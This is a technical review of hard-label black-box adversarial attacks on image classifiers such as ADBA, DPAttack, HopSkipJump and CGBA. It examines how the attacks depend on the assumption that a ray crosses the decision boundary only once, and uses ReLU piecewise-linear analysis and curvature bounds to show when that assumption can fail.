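ADBA relies on the unchanged-label inference when it rejects both candidates, when it raises the radius, and when it ranks one candidate above the other. In their equations, Wang and colleagues treat the label at a radius being the original one as equivalent to g(d) being greater than that radius. Without the single-crossing property, an original label at a radius does not imply that g(d) is greater than that radius. Suppose one candidate is the axis in the disc example and the other has a single crossing at 2.8. At radius 3, only the second candidate has a wrong label, so ADBA adopts it, even though the distance to the boundary along the axis is only 1.5.

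A variant called ADBA-md uses the distribution of boundary distances to set the test radius. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies below the test radius. If the two candidates are independent, their labels differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of one half when a = 0.5. The best test radius is therefore the median of the distribution. Each test then has a one-half chance of separating the candidates, so separating them takes two tests on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues fitted a distribution to measured distances, and its median lies more than nine-tenths of the way from zero to the current r. ADBA-md therefore first tests a radius slightly below r, whereas plain ADBA tests r/2.

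Wang and colleagues counted 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round for ADBA-md, 4.3 to 4.8 for ADBA, and about 10 for a full bisection in RayS. The low counts for ADBA-md and ADBA confirm that the two candidates' labels soon differ, but they aren't evidence that the candidate with the wrong label has the nearer boundary, because the labels differ just as quickly when the other ray has left the original class and returned.

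### DPAttack and BiLiSearch

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, keeps ADBA's paired comparisons and improves the starting direction. It builds that direction from random noise whose strength in each frequency band matches the variation in the image. The noise comes in square blocks, and the attack picks the block size by testing several candidate directions at the same radius. So even before the main search begins, it treats an unchanged label at that radius as evidence that the boundary lies farther out.

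A procedure called BiLiSearch then compares this direction with a second one made from randomly coloured squares. It combines a binary search with a line search, and returns the direction with the smaller boundary distance and that distance. The binary search requires the single-crossing property, unless the line search also checks, in fine enough steps, the distances that the binary search rules out.

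On ResNet-50, the frequency-based direction starts at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start. The shorter distance saves queries and makes later comparisons safer. If a test at 0.078 returns the original label, the result can mislead only if the ray has left the original class and returned to it within that distance. In a test at 0.354, this could happen anywhere along a distance more than four times as long.

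The main search flips groups of neighbouring coordinates that had the same sign in the starting direction, so that it doesn't cut through coherent patches. At the current radius r, it tests two candidates, d₁ and d₂, and updates as follows:

| Label of d₁ at r | Label of d₂ at r | New best direction |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | no change |
| wrong | original | nearer of d₁ and a stored direction |
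| original | wrong | nearer of d₂ and a stored direction |
| wrong | wrong | nearer of d₁ and d₂ |

The stored direction is an earlier candidate that was the only one of its pair to succeed. Keeping it lets the attack try a promising direction again, but doesn't help a candidate that has the original label at r, which the attack drops as ADBA does. To decide which of two directions is nearer the boundary, the attack also follows ADBA and reduces the radius until one of them no longer gives a wrong label. It then rejects that direction, even though the direction may have another adversarial interval at a smaller radius.

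### How well the attacks do

Wang and colleagues tested the older attacks and their own on six ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified images for each. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 and each attack had at most 10,000 queries per image. On ResNet-50 they report:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 |
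| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 |

RayS succeeded on at least 98.8% of the images for each of the six models. OPT and Sign-OPT had low success rates partly because of the choice of norm. As Chen and Gu point out, both attacks were designed for ℓ2 perturbations.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ResNet-50 with the same norm and budget, using 200 images and a range of query limits. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size separately for each image.

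| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These successes are valid because each is an image within the budget that has a wrong label. But they are weak evidence of how often the unchanged-label inference failed, since an attack that wrongly rejects one direction can still succeed along another. With 5,000 queries, all three attacks succeeded on every image, so any wrong rejections on this network used extra queries but did not prevent success.

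The evidence is less clear for adversarially trained networks. On one such ImageNet model, with a limit of 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of the images, ADBA on 45.0% and DPAttack on 48.5%. Each attack failed on more than half of the images, and the success rates do not show whether it failed because it rejected good directions, ran out of queries or had no adversarial example to find.

### From "usually continuous" to "proved"

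Papers on these attacks often describe g as continuous, and later papers make the claim more strongly than earlier ones. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues called g "usually continuous", explaining that a small change in direction usually leads to a small change in distance. They illustrated this with three classifiers in two dimensions. In one, a circle separates the two classes. The region inside the circle is convex, so every ray from a point inside leaves it once and g cannot jump. The other two are a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, and their plots of g show no jump either.

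"Usually" is fair. g is continuous at a direction if the scores are continuous and the margin along that direction turns negative as soon as it reaches zero. After a slight turn, the margin is still positive just before the old crossing and negative just after it, so the crossing can move only slightly. g can jump only where the ray touches the adversarial region without properly entering it, as at 14.5 degrees, or runs along the boundary for a while. A random direction is unlikely to do either, but a search that turns step by step from one side of the disc's edge to the other has to pass over a direction that does.

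A year later, Cheng, Singh and colleagues wrote that earlier work had shown g to be "usually smooth". The earlier paper had assumed smoothness, which is a stronger property than continuity, as a condition of its theorem. In the ADBA preprint, Wang and colleagues go further and write that previous works "proved" that the solution space is continuous, citing four papers, including those on OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS. The sentence remains in the published AAAI version.

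The sentence is unclear. It describes a search over radii and sign vectors, and because sign vectors are isolated points, continuity in the direction holds trivially. It may mean that the successful radii along each direction form one unbroken range. That would be the single-crossing property, which the papers on OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS don't prove. It can't be proved for networks in general, because a network with three hidden ReLU units can violate it.

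Both versions of the ADBA paper also overstate earlier work when they say that it proved that the best perturbation lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Chen and Gu had said only that the corners might provide solutions, and Liu and colleagues call the pattern an empirical observation. The corner claim is false in the disc example, where the nearest adversarial point is (1.5, 0), at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5. The four sign vectors point along the diagonals, which miss the disc, and the best of them reaches the half-plane at a distance of 5.

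Even a proof that g is continuous would not justify comparing directions by single labels. If the disc is replaced with a ring of adversarial points around x, at distances from 1.5 to 2.5 in every direction, then g equals 1.5 everywhere. This constant function meets every assumption of the convergence theorems. But a query at radius 3 returns the original label in directions that do not reach the half-plane before then, so the unchanged-label inference wrongly puts their boundaries beyond 3. The one-label comparison requires the label to change at most once along each ray. This condition neither implies nor follows from the smooth variation of g across directions that the theorems require.

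The ADBA paper also contains two definitions of the boundary, which differ on a ray with a re-entry. One is the infimum of the distances at which the label is wrong, which is the first-crossing distance. The other is a local definition. In the preprint, it takes g(d) to be a distance at which the label is wrong, such that the label is the original one at g(d) − Δ for all Δ between 0 and the search tolerance τ. The published version replaces "for all" with "there exists".

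On the axis of the disc example, with points on an edge counted as adversarial, the infimum is 1.5. Both 1.5 and 5 satisfy the preprint's local definition, because the points just before each have the original label. The published definition is looser and admits every distance from 1.5 up to, but not including, 1.5 + τ, and every distance from 5 up to 5 + τ. It accurately describes what bisection returns at whichever crossing it finds.

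If the ray has only one crossing from the original class to another, the preprint's local definition gives the infimum and the published one gives a value within τ of it. The single-crossing property ensures that there is only one such crossing, but the definitions can also agree when the property fails. For example, if the search along the axis stops at 4, the only such crossing is at 1.5 and the definitions agree, but a query at 3 returns the original label.

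## Estimating which way the boundary faces

OPT and Sign-OPT look for a better direction by turning the current one and checking whether the boundary is closer along the new one. Other hard-label attacks find a point on the boundary and estimate the normal vector there, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the adversarial region. If the boundary is flat, the shortest path from x to the boundary runs along this vector, so one good estimate can replace many comparisons between directions.

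### One iteration of HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* starts from any adversarial point and repeats a short cycle. Suppose x is at the origin of a plane, every point at height 3 or above has a wrong label, and the attack has found an adversarial point at (8, 6).

It first bisects the segment between that point and x to find the boundary point z = (4, 3), at a distance of 5. Bisection stops when the remaining interval is a fraction θ of the segment. With n coordinates, θ is n^(−3/2) for ℓ2 perturbations and n^(−2) for ℓ∞ perturbations. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so one bisection takes 26 queries in the ℓ2 norm and 35 in the ℓ∞ norm.

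Next, the attack probes the surroundings of z. It draws B random vectors u_i of length 1, queries the points z + δu_i, and records φ_i = +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one. Its estimate of the normal is

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_i − φ̄) · u_i

where φ̄ is the average of the recorded values. Probes with a wrong label pull v towards themselves, and the others push it away. Subtracting φ̄ doesn't change the expected direction, but it makes the estimate less noisy when most probes have the same label. The first iteration uses 100 probes, and the jth uses 100√j.

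The probe radius is δ = D/n, where D is the distance from x to the point where bisection started. If D is 10, δ is about 0.000066 for the colour image. A random unit vector in n dimensions has a component of about 1/√n along any given direction, so a typical probe moves about δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. This distance equals the bisection tolerance in the ℓ2 norm. With a much smaller radius, nearly all the probes could land on the same side of the boundary as z, and their labels would carry almost no information.

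The attack then steps along v into the adversarial region. It first tries a step equal to the distance from x to z divided by √j, and halves the step until the label at the new point is wrong. If v is exactly the normal, the first step in the example has length 5 and ends at (4, 8). From there the attack bisects back towards x and reaches the boundary at (1.5, 3), a distance of 3.35 from x. A second iteration reduces the distance to 3.11, and later ones approach the minimum of 3.

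The published algorithm doesn't check that the new distance is smaller than the old one. The segment from (4, 8) to x is 8.94 long, so if it crossed the boundary several times, bisection could return a crossing farther from x than z was.

The ℓ∞ version uses only the signs of v. It bisects over a limit on how much each pixel can change, so its path can bend and cross even an affine classifier's boundary more than once, like the clipped ray in the two-pixel example.

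On ImageNet with ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations had a median ℓ2 size of 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. OPT's medians at the same query counts were 33.60 and 5.26. HopSkipJump's targeted version had a median of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* suggests that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may trap the attack in a bad local minimum.

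### The smoothness conditions

One theorem in the paper covers an idealised attack that knows the exact gradient, on a problem with two classes. It assumes that the score difference is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate within the ball around x that reaches the starting point, and that the gradient's size stays above some positive value on the boundary. Under these assumptions, the attack converges to a stationary point, where the line from x to z is perpendicular to the boundary, if its steps shrink in proportion to j^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The actual attack uses q = 1/2, just outside this range. A ReLU network also violates the assumptions wherever its slope jumps.

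The second theorem concerns the probes. If the gradient of the score difference changes by at most L per unit of distance near z, and has size G at z, then the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²n² / (8G²)

As δ shrinks to zero, the cosine approaches 1 and the expected direction becomes exact. But with the radius the attack uses, δn equals D, and the bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(LD/G)², which is positive only if LD is below about 0.94G. Because L/G limits how sharply the boundary can bend, the guarantee is useful only if the boundary is nearly flat over a distance comparable to the whole perturbation, even though the probes travel only a tiny fraction of that distance. The bound is a worst case, and the estimator probably works under much weaker conditions.

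The theorem also applies only to the average estimate. If the boundary is perfectly flat and the input has 150,528 coordinates, the cosine between a single estimate from 100 probes and the true normal is typically about 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles. More probes reduce this random error.

Neither theorem limits the number of crossings. The first requires only that the score difference be zero at the new point, and it doesn't specify which crossing to use if the segment has several.

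### A second sheet among the probes

More probes don't help if the error comes from a second sheet, meaning another piece of the boundary close to z. If z is the centre of a clock face of radius δ, the probes land around the rim. When the boundary runs from 9 o'clock to 3 o'clock and the region above it is adversarial, the average of the probes points to 12 o'clock, which is the correct normal.

If a second, vertical sheet is added halfway between the centre and 3 o'clock, with the original label everywhere to its right, the probes between 1 and 3 o'clock get the original label instead of a wrong one. The expected estimate then turns to 11 o'clock, an error of 30 degrees. Halving the probe radius removes the error, because no probe then passes the second sheet.

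If a second sheet runs parallel to the first, so that the adversarial region is a strip ending halfway between the centre and 12 o'clock, the expected estimate still points to 12. But the average is only about 13% as long as with one sheet, so random error can easily outweigh it.

On real images, a second sheet affects the estimate only if its distance from z is much less than δ. A probe moves only about δ/√n along any given direction, so nearly all probes miss a flat sheet that is more than a few times that distance from z. If D is 10 on the colour image, δ/√n is 0.00000017. HopSkipJump's probes are therefore unlikely to reach a second sheet unless z lies almost exactly where two sheets meet.

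### Along the normal or along a semicircle

GeoDA (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) treats the boundary as a plane. It searches directly from x along the estimated normal, whereas HopSkipJump steps from z and then bisects back (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023, *CGBA*). In the first example, with the boundary at height 3, GeoDA would go straight up from the origin if the estimate were exact and find the nearest boundary point, (0, 3), in one iteration. If the estimate were 20 degrees off, it would find a boundary point 3.19 from the origin.

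The normal at z is a poor direction to search from x if the boundary curves between z and the new boundary point. The search may then find a boundary point no closer to x than z is, or miss the adversarial region.

CGBA estimates the normal in much the same way, but searches along a semicircle. Its diameter is the segment from x to z, and it lies in the plane containing this segment and the estimated normal. A point on the semicircle at an angle ψ from the direction of z is r·cos ψ away from x, where r is the distance from x to z. The attack tests angles of 45, 67.5, 78.75 degrees and so on until it finds the original label. It then bisects the arc between that point and z until the ends are within 0.0001 of each other.

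For a flat boundary, this works because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The semicircle from the origin to (4, 3) passes through (0, 3), and would still do so if the estimated normal were 20 degrees off. In an image with thousands of coordinates, an error in the normal tilts the plane of the search, and the semicircle gives the best point in the tilted plane. No point on the semicircle is farther from x than z is, so the perturbation cannot grow, whatever the shape of the boundary.

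Bisection on the semicircle needs a single crossing on the arc it searches. Suppose the label is wrong from 0 to 30 degrees, original from 30 to 50, wrong again from 50 to 70, and original after that. The test at 45 degrees gives the original label, so the attack bisects between 0 and 45 and stops at 30, where the distance from x is 87% of the old distance. At the 70-degree crossing, it would be only 34%. This can happen even if every ray from x crosses the boundary only once, because the distance to the boundary may rise and fall several times as the direction turns.

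CGBA's probes also reach farther than HopSkipJump's, so a second sheet can be farther from z and still bias CGBA's estimate. The probes are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 in each coordinate. Along a given direction in the space CGBA searches, they move over a thousand times as far as HopSkipJump's do when D is 10.

### How much the semicircle helps

The appendix to *CGBA* compares the two searches on a boundary shaped like a parabola, y = x²/(4p) + h, with the input at the origin. The shortest distance from the input to the boundary is h, and a smaller p makes the boundary more curved. On a flat boundary with an exact normal, both searches find h in one step.

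The appendix then sets p = h and takes the boundary point at an angle of 45 degrees, where the distance is 2.83h. The search along the normal finds a point on the other side of the parabola at the same distance, and repeating the search leads back to the first point. The semicircular search finds a point at 1.12h, which is 60.3% closer. In the corresponding case at more than 45 degrees, the search along the normal misses the boundary.

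The 60.3% figure comes from an extreme case in which the line from the input is tangent to the parabola at the starting point, so turning the line even slightly in the wrong direction makes it miss the adversarial region. If p is 2h and the angle is still 45 degrees, the same equations give 1.05h for the search along the normal and 1.01h for the semicircle, a difference of about 4%.

Reza and colleagues also ran both searches on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the same starting boundary points. They varied the number of queries for the normal from 0 to 500. The semicircular search gave a clearly smaller median perturbation throughout, though they report this comparison only as a plot. For the complete untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 perturbations were:

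| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

SurFree also searches along a semicircle, but it chooses the plane at random and doesn't estimate a normal. It still beats HopSkipJump and GeoDA at 5,000 queries, which suggests that the semicircle accounts for part of CGBA's advantage. GeoDA leads HopSkipJump at first and falls behind later, as one would expect if treating the boundary as flat gives quick gains until the boundary's curvature starts to matter.

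The attacks also differ in which image frequencies they search. GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA search only a reduced set. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA's median after 1,000 queries ranged from 4.72 to 10.49, depending only on the size of the reduction. Results also vary between papers. HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries is 1.79 here but was 0.84 in its own paper, which used a different and smaller set of images.

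Searching along the semicircle is harder in targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues traced the boundary in one plane for each of five untargeted and five targeted cases. It curved gently in the untargeted cases but sharply around a narrow adversarial region in the targeted ones. Their variant for targeted attacks, CGBA-H, therefore makes smaller turns. It tests half the angle between the direction of z and the normal, then a quarter, and so on, until it finds an adversarial point on the semicircle. It then bisects along the straight line from that point to x. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation size after 5,000 queries was 21.83, compared with 41.71 for CGBA.

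Reza and colleagues also find a better starting point for a targeted attack by comparing the directions of up to 50 images from the target class. They test each direction at the shortest distance found so far and drop it if the point there doesn't have the target label. This is the targeted version of the unchanged-label inference. With one direction, the starting perturbation was about 85. Using 50 reduced it by more than 30 and took around 110 extra queries.

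### Measuring curvature during the attack

In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) mix the current direction with the normal as the attack proceeds, in proportions that depend on a weight k. A binary search finds k_bridge, the weight at which the mixed direction has the same distance to the boundary as the current one. They observed that two-thirds of k_bridge gives a nearly optimal direction, and the attack uses that weight.

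They also use k_bridge to describe the boundary's shape and to detect when the attack is stuck in a local optimum. A small k_bridge can reveal high curvature, probably because in a narrow, sharply curved adversarial region, a small turn is enough to bring the distance back to its old value.

If the unchanged-label inference holds, each step of this search needs only one label, taken at the current distance. The tested points then lie on an arc of constant radius around x. If that arc leaves the adversarial region, enters another one and leaves that one too, several weights satisfy the definition of k_bridge, and the binary search returns only one of them.

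*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2026) builds on CGBA to estimate curvature from labels, and reports a statistical link between a classifier's curvature and its robustness. Sun withdrew the 2025 preprint with the comment that it "contains several flaws", so the link needs independent confirmation.

### A correct normal on a farther sheet

These attacks rely on three assumptions about the boundary, which concern different distances:

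| Assumption | Where it must hold | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary | around z, within reach of the probes | the estimated normal is wrong |
| Low curvature | from z to the next boundary point | a correct normal leads to a poor point, or to none |
| Single crossing | on the whole path that the attack bisects | bisection may stop at a farther crossing |

The first two can hold while the third fails. The earlier plane has an adversarial disc of radius 0.5 around (2, 0) and an adversarial half-plane that starts where the first coordinate is 5. Suppose HopSkipJump has reached z = (5, 2) on the edge of the half-plane, and every estimate of the normal is exact. The edge is straight, so curvature causes no error either.

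The first step goes from (5, 2) to about (10.4, 2). The segment back to x passes through the disc between distances 1.64 and 2.29 from x, and crosses the edge of the half-plane at 5.09. Bisection tests 5.29, where the label is wrong, and then 2.64, where the label is the original. It then discards everything closer to x, including the disc, and returns 5.09. In every later iteration, the first midpoint falls in the gap between the disc and the half-plane, so bisection discards the disc immediately. The attack converges to (5, 0), where the line from x is perpendicular to the boundary. This point satisfies the theorem's definition of a stationary point, but the nearest adversarial point is 1.5 from x.

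CGBA reaches (5, 0) in one iteration and stays there. Its semicircle from (5, 2) goes around the disc without touching it, as do both semicircles between x and (5, 0).

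## How many label changes a network can have on a line

The disc, the half-plane and the three-ReLU network are all constructed examples in which the single-crossing property fails. In an actual network, how many times the label can change along a ray depends on how many times the class scores bend along it. For ReLU networks, anyone with the weights can count these bends exactly.

### Cutting a line into straight pieces

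A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus constants, with ReLU layers. Along a line, every value that enters the first ReLU layer changes at a constant rate, and the ReLU's output changes rate only where that value crosses zero. Between neighbouring crossings, every value that enters the next ReLU layer also changes at a constant rate, so the same argument applies there. The scores are therefore piecewise affine along the line, which means that the line splits into finitely many pieces and every score changes at a constant rate on each piece.

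Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, turn this argument into an algorithm called ExactLine. It takes two inputs, Q and R, and lists the endpoints of all the pieces between them. An affine layer adds no endpoints. In a ReLU layer, the ith value goes from Q_i to R_i and reaches zero at the fraction

α_i = −Q_i / (R_i − Q_i)

of the way. ExactLine cuts the segment at every α_i between 0 and 1 and sorts the cuts. For the next layer, it takes each piece separately. The earlier layers map a piece to another straight segment, so the algorithm finds the cuts on that segment in the same way and carries them back to the same fractions of the original piece.

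Their worked example is a one-layer network that takes a person's age and income and computes a loan-approval score and a premium. The applicant is 20 and earns $30,000, and expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. Over those ten years, the approval score's value before the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, and the premium's falls from 4 to −2. The score's value reaches zero a third of the way along, at age 23.3, and the premium's reaches zero two-thirds of the way along, at 26.7. These two points divide the line into three pieces. After the ReLU, the approval score is zero on the first piece and the premium is zero on the last.

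On the small three-ReLU network, ExactLine cuts the segment from t = 0 to t = 4 at t = 1 and t = 2. The margins at t = 0, 1, 2 and 4 are 1, −1, 1 and −3. Because the margin is linear between these points, interpolation gives all three crossings, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, without any search. A hard-label attacker can't run ExactLine, because it requires the network's weights. An evaluator who has the weights can use it to check whether the distance an attack returns is the distance to the first crossing.

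A ReLU layer with d units cuts a segment at most d times, leaving at most d + 1 pieces. The next layer can cut each of those pieces d times. After l layers there are at most (d + 1)^l pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write as O(d^l). This bound grows polynomially with the width but exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, the inputs to most units keep the same sign along the whole segment, so those units cut nothing, and the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It also handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each window, by cutting wherever a different value becomes the largest. Very large pooling layers push the running time on ImageNet networks above an hour. Floating-point rounding can also shift the computed endpoints slightly.

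### Crossings within one piece

Within a piece, the network behaves like an affine classifier, so the margin is concave, meaning its slope never increases. A concave function is positive on at most one interval. The label can therefore change at most twice within a piece, and only by returning to the original class before leaving it.

The label can change twice within one linear piece only if there are more than two classes, because with two classes the margin is linear and changes sign at most once. For an example with three classes, suppose the original class scores 0 along a piece and its two rivals score 1 − t and t − 2. The first rival leads until t = 1, the original class leads between t = 1 and t = 2, and the second rival leads after t = 2.

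If a ray starts with the original label and has p pieces, the original label holds on at most p separate stretches, the first starting at the input. That allows at most p − 1 re-entries and 2p − 1 crossings. With two classes, the limit is p crossings (ignoring exact ties), and the small network reaches it with three crossings on three pieces. These are only upper limits, since the scores can bend many times without another class scoring higher than the original.

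### A thousand crossings from twenty units

The standard worst case uses the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 2x for x up to 1/2, and 2 − 2x from there to 1

Two ReLU units compute the tent function f from x = 0 to x = 1, because f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) on that range. Applying f to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so f(f(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, f(x) falls back to 0, and f(f(x)) traces a second tent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the tent as a reusable module, since its output always lies between 0 and 1 and is a valid input for the next copy.

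Each further composition doubles the number of tents. Composing k copies of the tent function gives 2^(k−1) tents, and each crosses the level 1/2 once on the way up and once on the way down, for a total of 2^k crossings. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves this for a more general family of triangle-shaped functions.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives an earlier and more elementary version that uses two layers per tent, because an extra ReLU sets the output to zero when the input is outside the range from 0 to 1. Inside that range, the extra ReLU changes nothing, so the next tent's two units can take the weighted sum directly, and each tent needs only one layer of two units.

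| Layers of two units | Crossings of 1/2 | First crossing | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/2,048 | 1,024 |

The ten-layer version becomes a classifier if the original class has a constant score of 1/2 and the other class's score is the network's output. The label changes at t = 1/2,048 and then every 1/1,024 after that, and it is wrong on half of the range from 0 to 1. Bisection can't start from t = 1 because that point has the original label. A coarse scan with a step of 1/512 would make 512 queries and report no adversarial point on the ray, because each test point falls at the foot of a tent, where the output is 0 and the label is the original one. This can also happen in a network with any number of inputs, for example if it applies these layers to one coordinate and ignores the rest.

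The construction needs few units because the network is deep. A single hidden layer with N units cuts a line into at most N + 1 pieces, so a two-class network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units for 1,024 crossings. The ten-layer network needs 20. For a ReLU network with N units in l layers, thresholded at 1/2, Telgarsky's upper bound on the number of stretches of constant label along any line is 2·(2N/l)^l, where the number of units appears only in the base and the number of layers is the exponent. Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, also lack this kind of depth. A sum of 100 trees with 50 nodes each has at most 10,000 stretches.

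*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives upper and lower bounds on the largest possible number of linear pieces. The bounds are exact for one-dimensional inputs, which includes a network on a line, since its input is effectively the single number t.

A much shallower network can't closely approximate the oscillation unless it has exponentially many units. For every k, Telgarsky constructs a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, and shows that any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with older results on logic circuits, where removing layers can also force an exponential increase in size.

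### The average number of pieces

The tent construction requires exact weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also found that the average number of pieces a randomly initialised network has along a fixed line segment is roughly proportional to the length of the segment times the number of units, which is far below the exponential maximum.

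A unit adds a bend wherever its input passes its threshold. If the input changes at a moderate rate along the line, it can't cross a wide range many times, so it will pass a randomly placed threshold only a few times. In the ten-layer tent network, the input to the last layer crosses the range between 0 and 1 a total of 512 times. One unit has its threshold at 1/2, so it adds 512 bends, but this requires its input to have a slope of 512.

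The result depends on several conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases, even when all the other parameters are known. This excludes networks that start with every bias at zero.
- The weights and biases are independent of each other.
- No bias has a density above some finite limit C_bias, so the thresholds don't pile up at one value.
- The gradient of each unit's input has an average size of at most C_grad, wherever in the input space one measures it.

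For a ReLU network with a one-dimensional input, the expected number of bends per unit of length is then at most

2 · C_grad · C_bias · (number of units)

Depth can still affect the bound through C_grad. With a common way of scaling the initial weights, Hanin and Rolnick give C_grad = C·exp(C·Σ 1/n_j), where n_j is the width of layer j and C is a constant. The sum is 0.1 for ten layers of width 100 and 5 for ten layers of width two. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, the bound grows exponentially with depth, so it gives linear growth only for networks that are wide compared with their depth.

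The theorem also assumes a line chosen independently of the weights. An attack chooses its directions by querying the network, so its rays depend on the weights, and the average over random networks may not describe them. The average also doesn't limit any single network, and Hanin and Rolnick left the variance to later work.

Hanin and Rolnick's experiments agree with the theory and also cover training. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted pieces along lines through the origin and a random training image, averaging over six runs with 100 lines each. At initialisation there was about one piece per unit. The count fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 epochs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates the count at initialisation with two random networks, a shallow one with 114 pieces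 and a deep one with 110. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), Hanin and Rolnick's companion paper also found similar growth in deep and shallow networks for higher-dimensional slices of the input space.

For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, one piece per unit means about 192 pieces, compared with a worst-case limit of 65³, or 274,625. A huge number of crossings is therefore very unlikely at initialisation. But 192 pieces still allow up to 191 crossings after the first, and a single re-entry needs only two pieces, one on which the margin falls below zero and one on which it rises above zero again.

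Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from a random input to the nearest bend in any direction. For a network with n units, the average was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, or about 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 units. All the scores are affine up to the nearest bend, so a ray that starts with the original label has at most one crossing before that distance. A guarantee over a longer range has to allow the scores to bend but limit how much.

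### A condition on slope and curvature

Suppose first that there are two classes and the margin is a smooth function of t. It starts at M > 0 and initially falls at the rate s > 0, and its second derivative is never larger than L in size. The slope at distance t is then at most −s + L·t, so the margin keeps falling at least until t = s/L. Its value is at most

M − s·t + L·t²/2

which equals M − s²/(2L) at t = s/L. If M is less than s²/(2L), the margin has fallen continuously from a positive value to a negative one, and there is exactly one crossing before s/L. If M is larger, there is still at most one crossing before s/L, but there may be none.

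The same reasoning locates the crossing. The margin also can't fall faster than M − s·t − L·t²/2, so g(d) lies between the points where the two curves reach zero:

(√(s² + 2LM) − s)/L ≤ g(d) ≤ (s − √(s² − 2LM))/L

When M = 1, s = 2 and L = 1, the condition holds because 1 is less than 2. The only crossing before t = 2 lies between 0.45 and 0.59.

If the limit L is known to hold only up to s/L, nothing follows about the ray beyond that distance. The margins 1 − 2t + t²/2 and 1 − 2t − t²/2 both have these values of M, s and L. The first crosses zero at t = 0.59, stops falling at t = 2 and rises back to zero at t = 3.41, where the original label returns. The second crosses zero at t = 0.45 and keeps falling. A limit that holds farther out can rule out a return to the original label up to (s + √(s² − 2LM))/L, because the upper curve stays negative until then. In the example, that distance is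 3.41, where the first margin returns to zero.

With more than two classes, the margin has a kink wherever the nearest rival changes, so one has to apply the condition to the lead over each rival separately. It is enough for the condition to hold for every rival that could catch up within the range. Each such rival then overtakes the original class once and stays ahead, and the guarantee holds up to the smallest of their s/L values. If only one rival satisfies the condition, another might overtake earlier and then fall behind again.

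Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same two curves to all directions at once. No adversarial example exists within the lower distance, and one is guaranteed to exist at the upper distance, which they call an attack certificate. The upper distance is available only if 2LM is at most s² for at least one rival, where s is the size of the gradient. This is the condition above, except that it allows equality.

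The method requires a network with a continuous gradient, such as one built from tanh units. A ReLU network has no finite L at a bend. The small network's slope jumps from −2 to +2 at t = 1, so its margin switches abruptly from falling to rising.

Even for smooth networks, the provable value of L can be large. When one function g feeds into another function h, with steepest slopes K_g and K_h and curvature limits L_g and L_h, Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of the combination by

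K_h·L_g + L_h·K_g²

If every layer has a steepest slope of 2 and a curvature limit of 1, the bound L on the network's curvature is 1 for one layer, 6 for two, 28 for three and 120 for four. With an initial slope s of 2, the guaranteed range s/L shrinks from 2 for one layer to 1/60 for four. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that deep networks trained without a penalty on curvature can have large curvature bounds and therefore small certificates.

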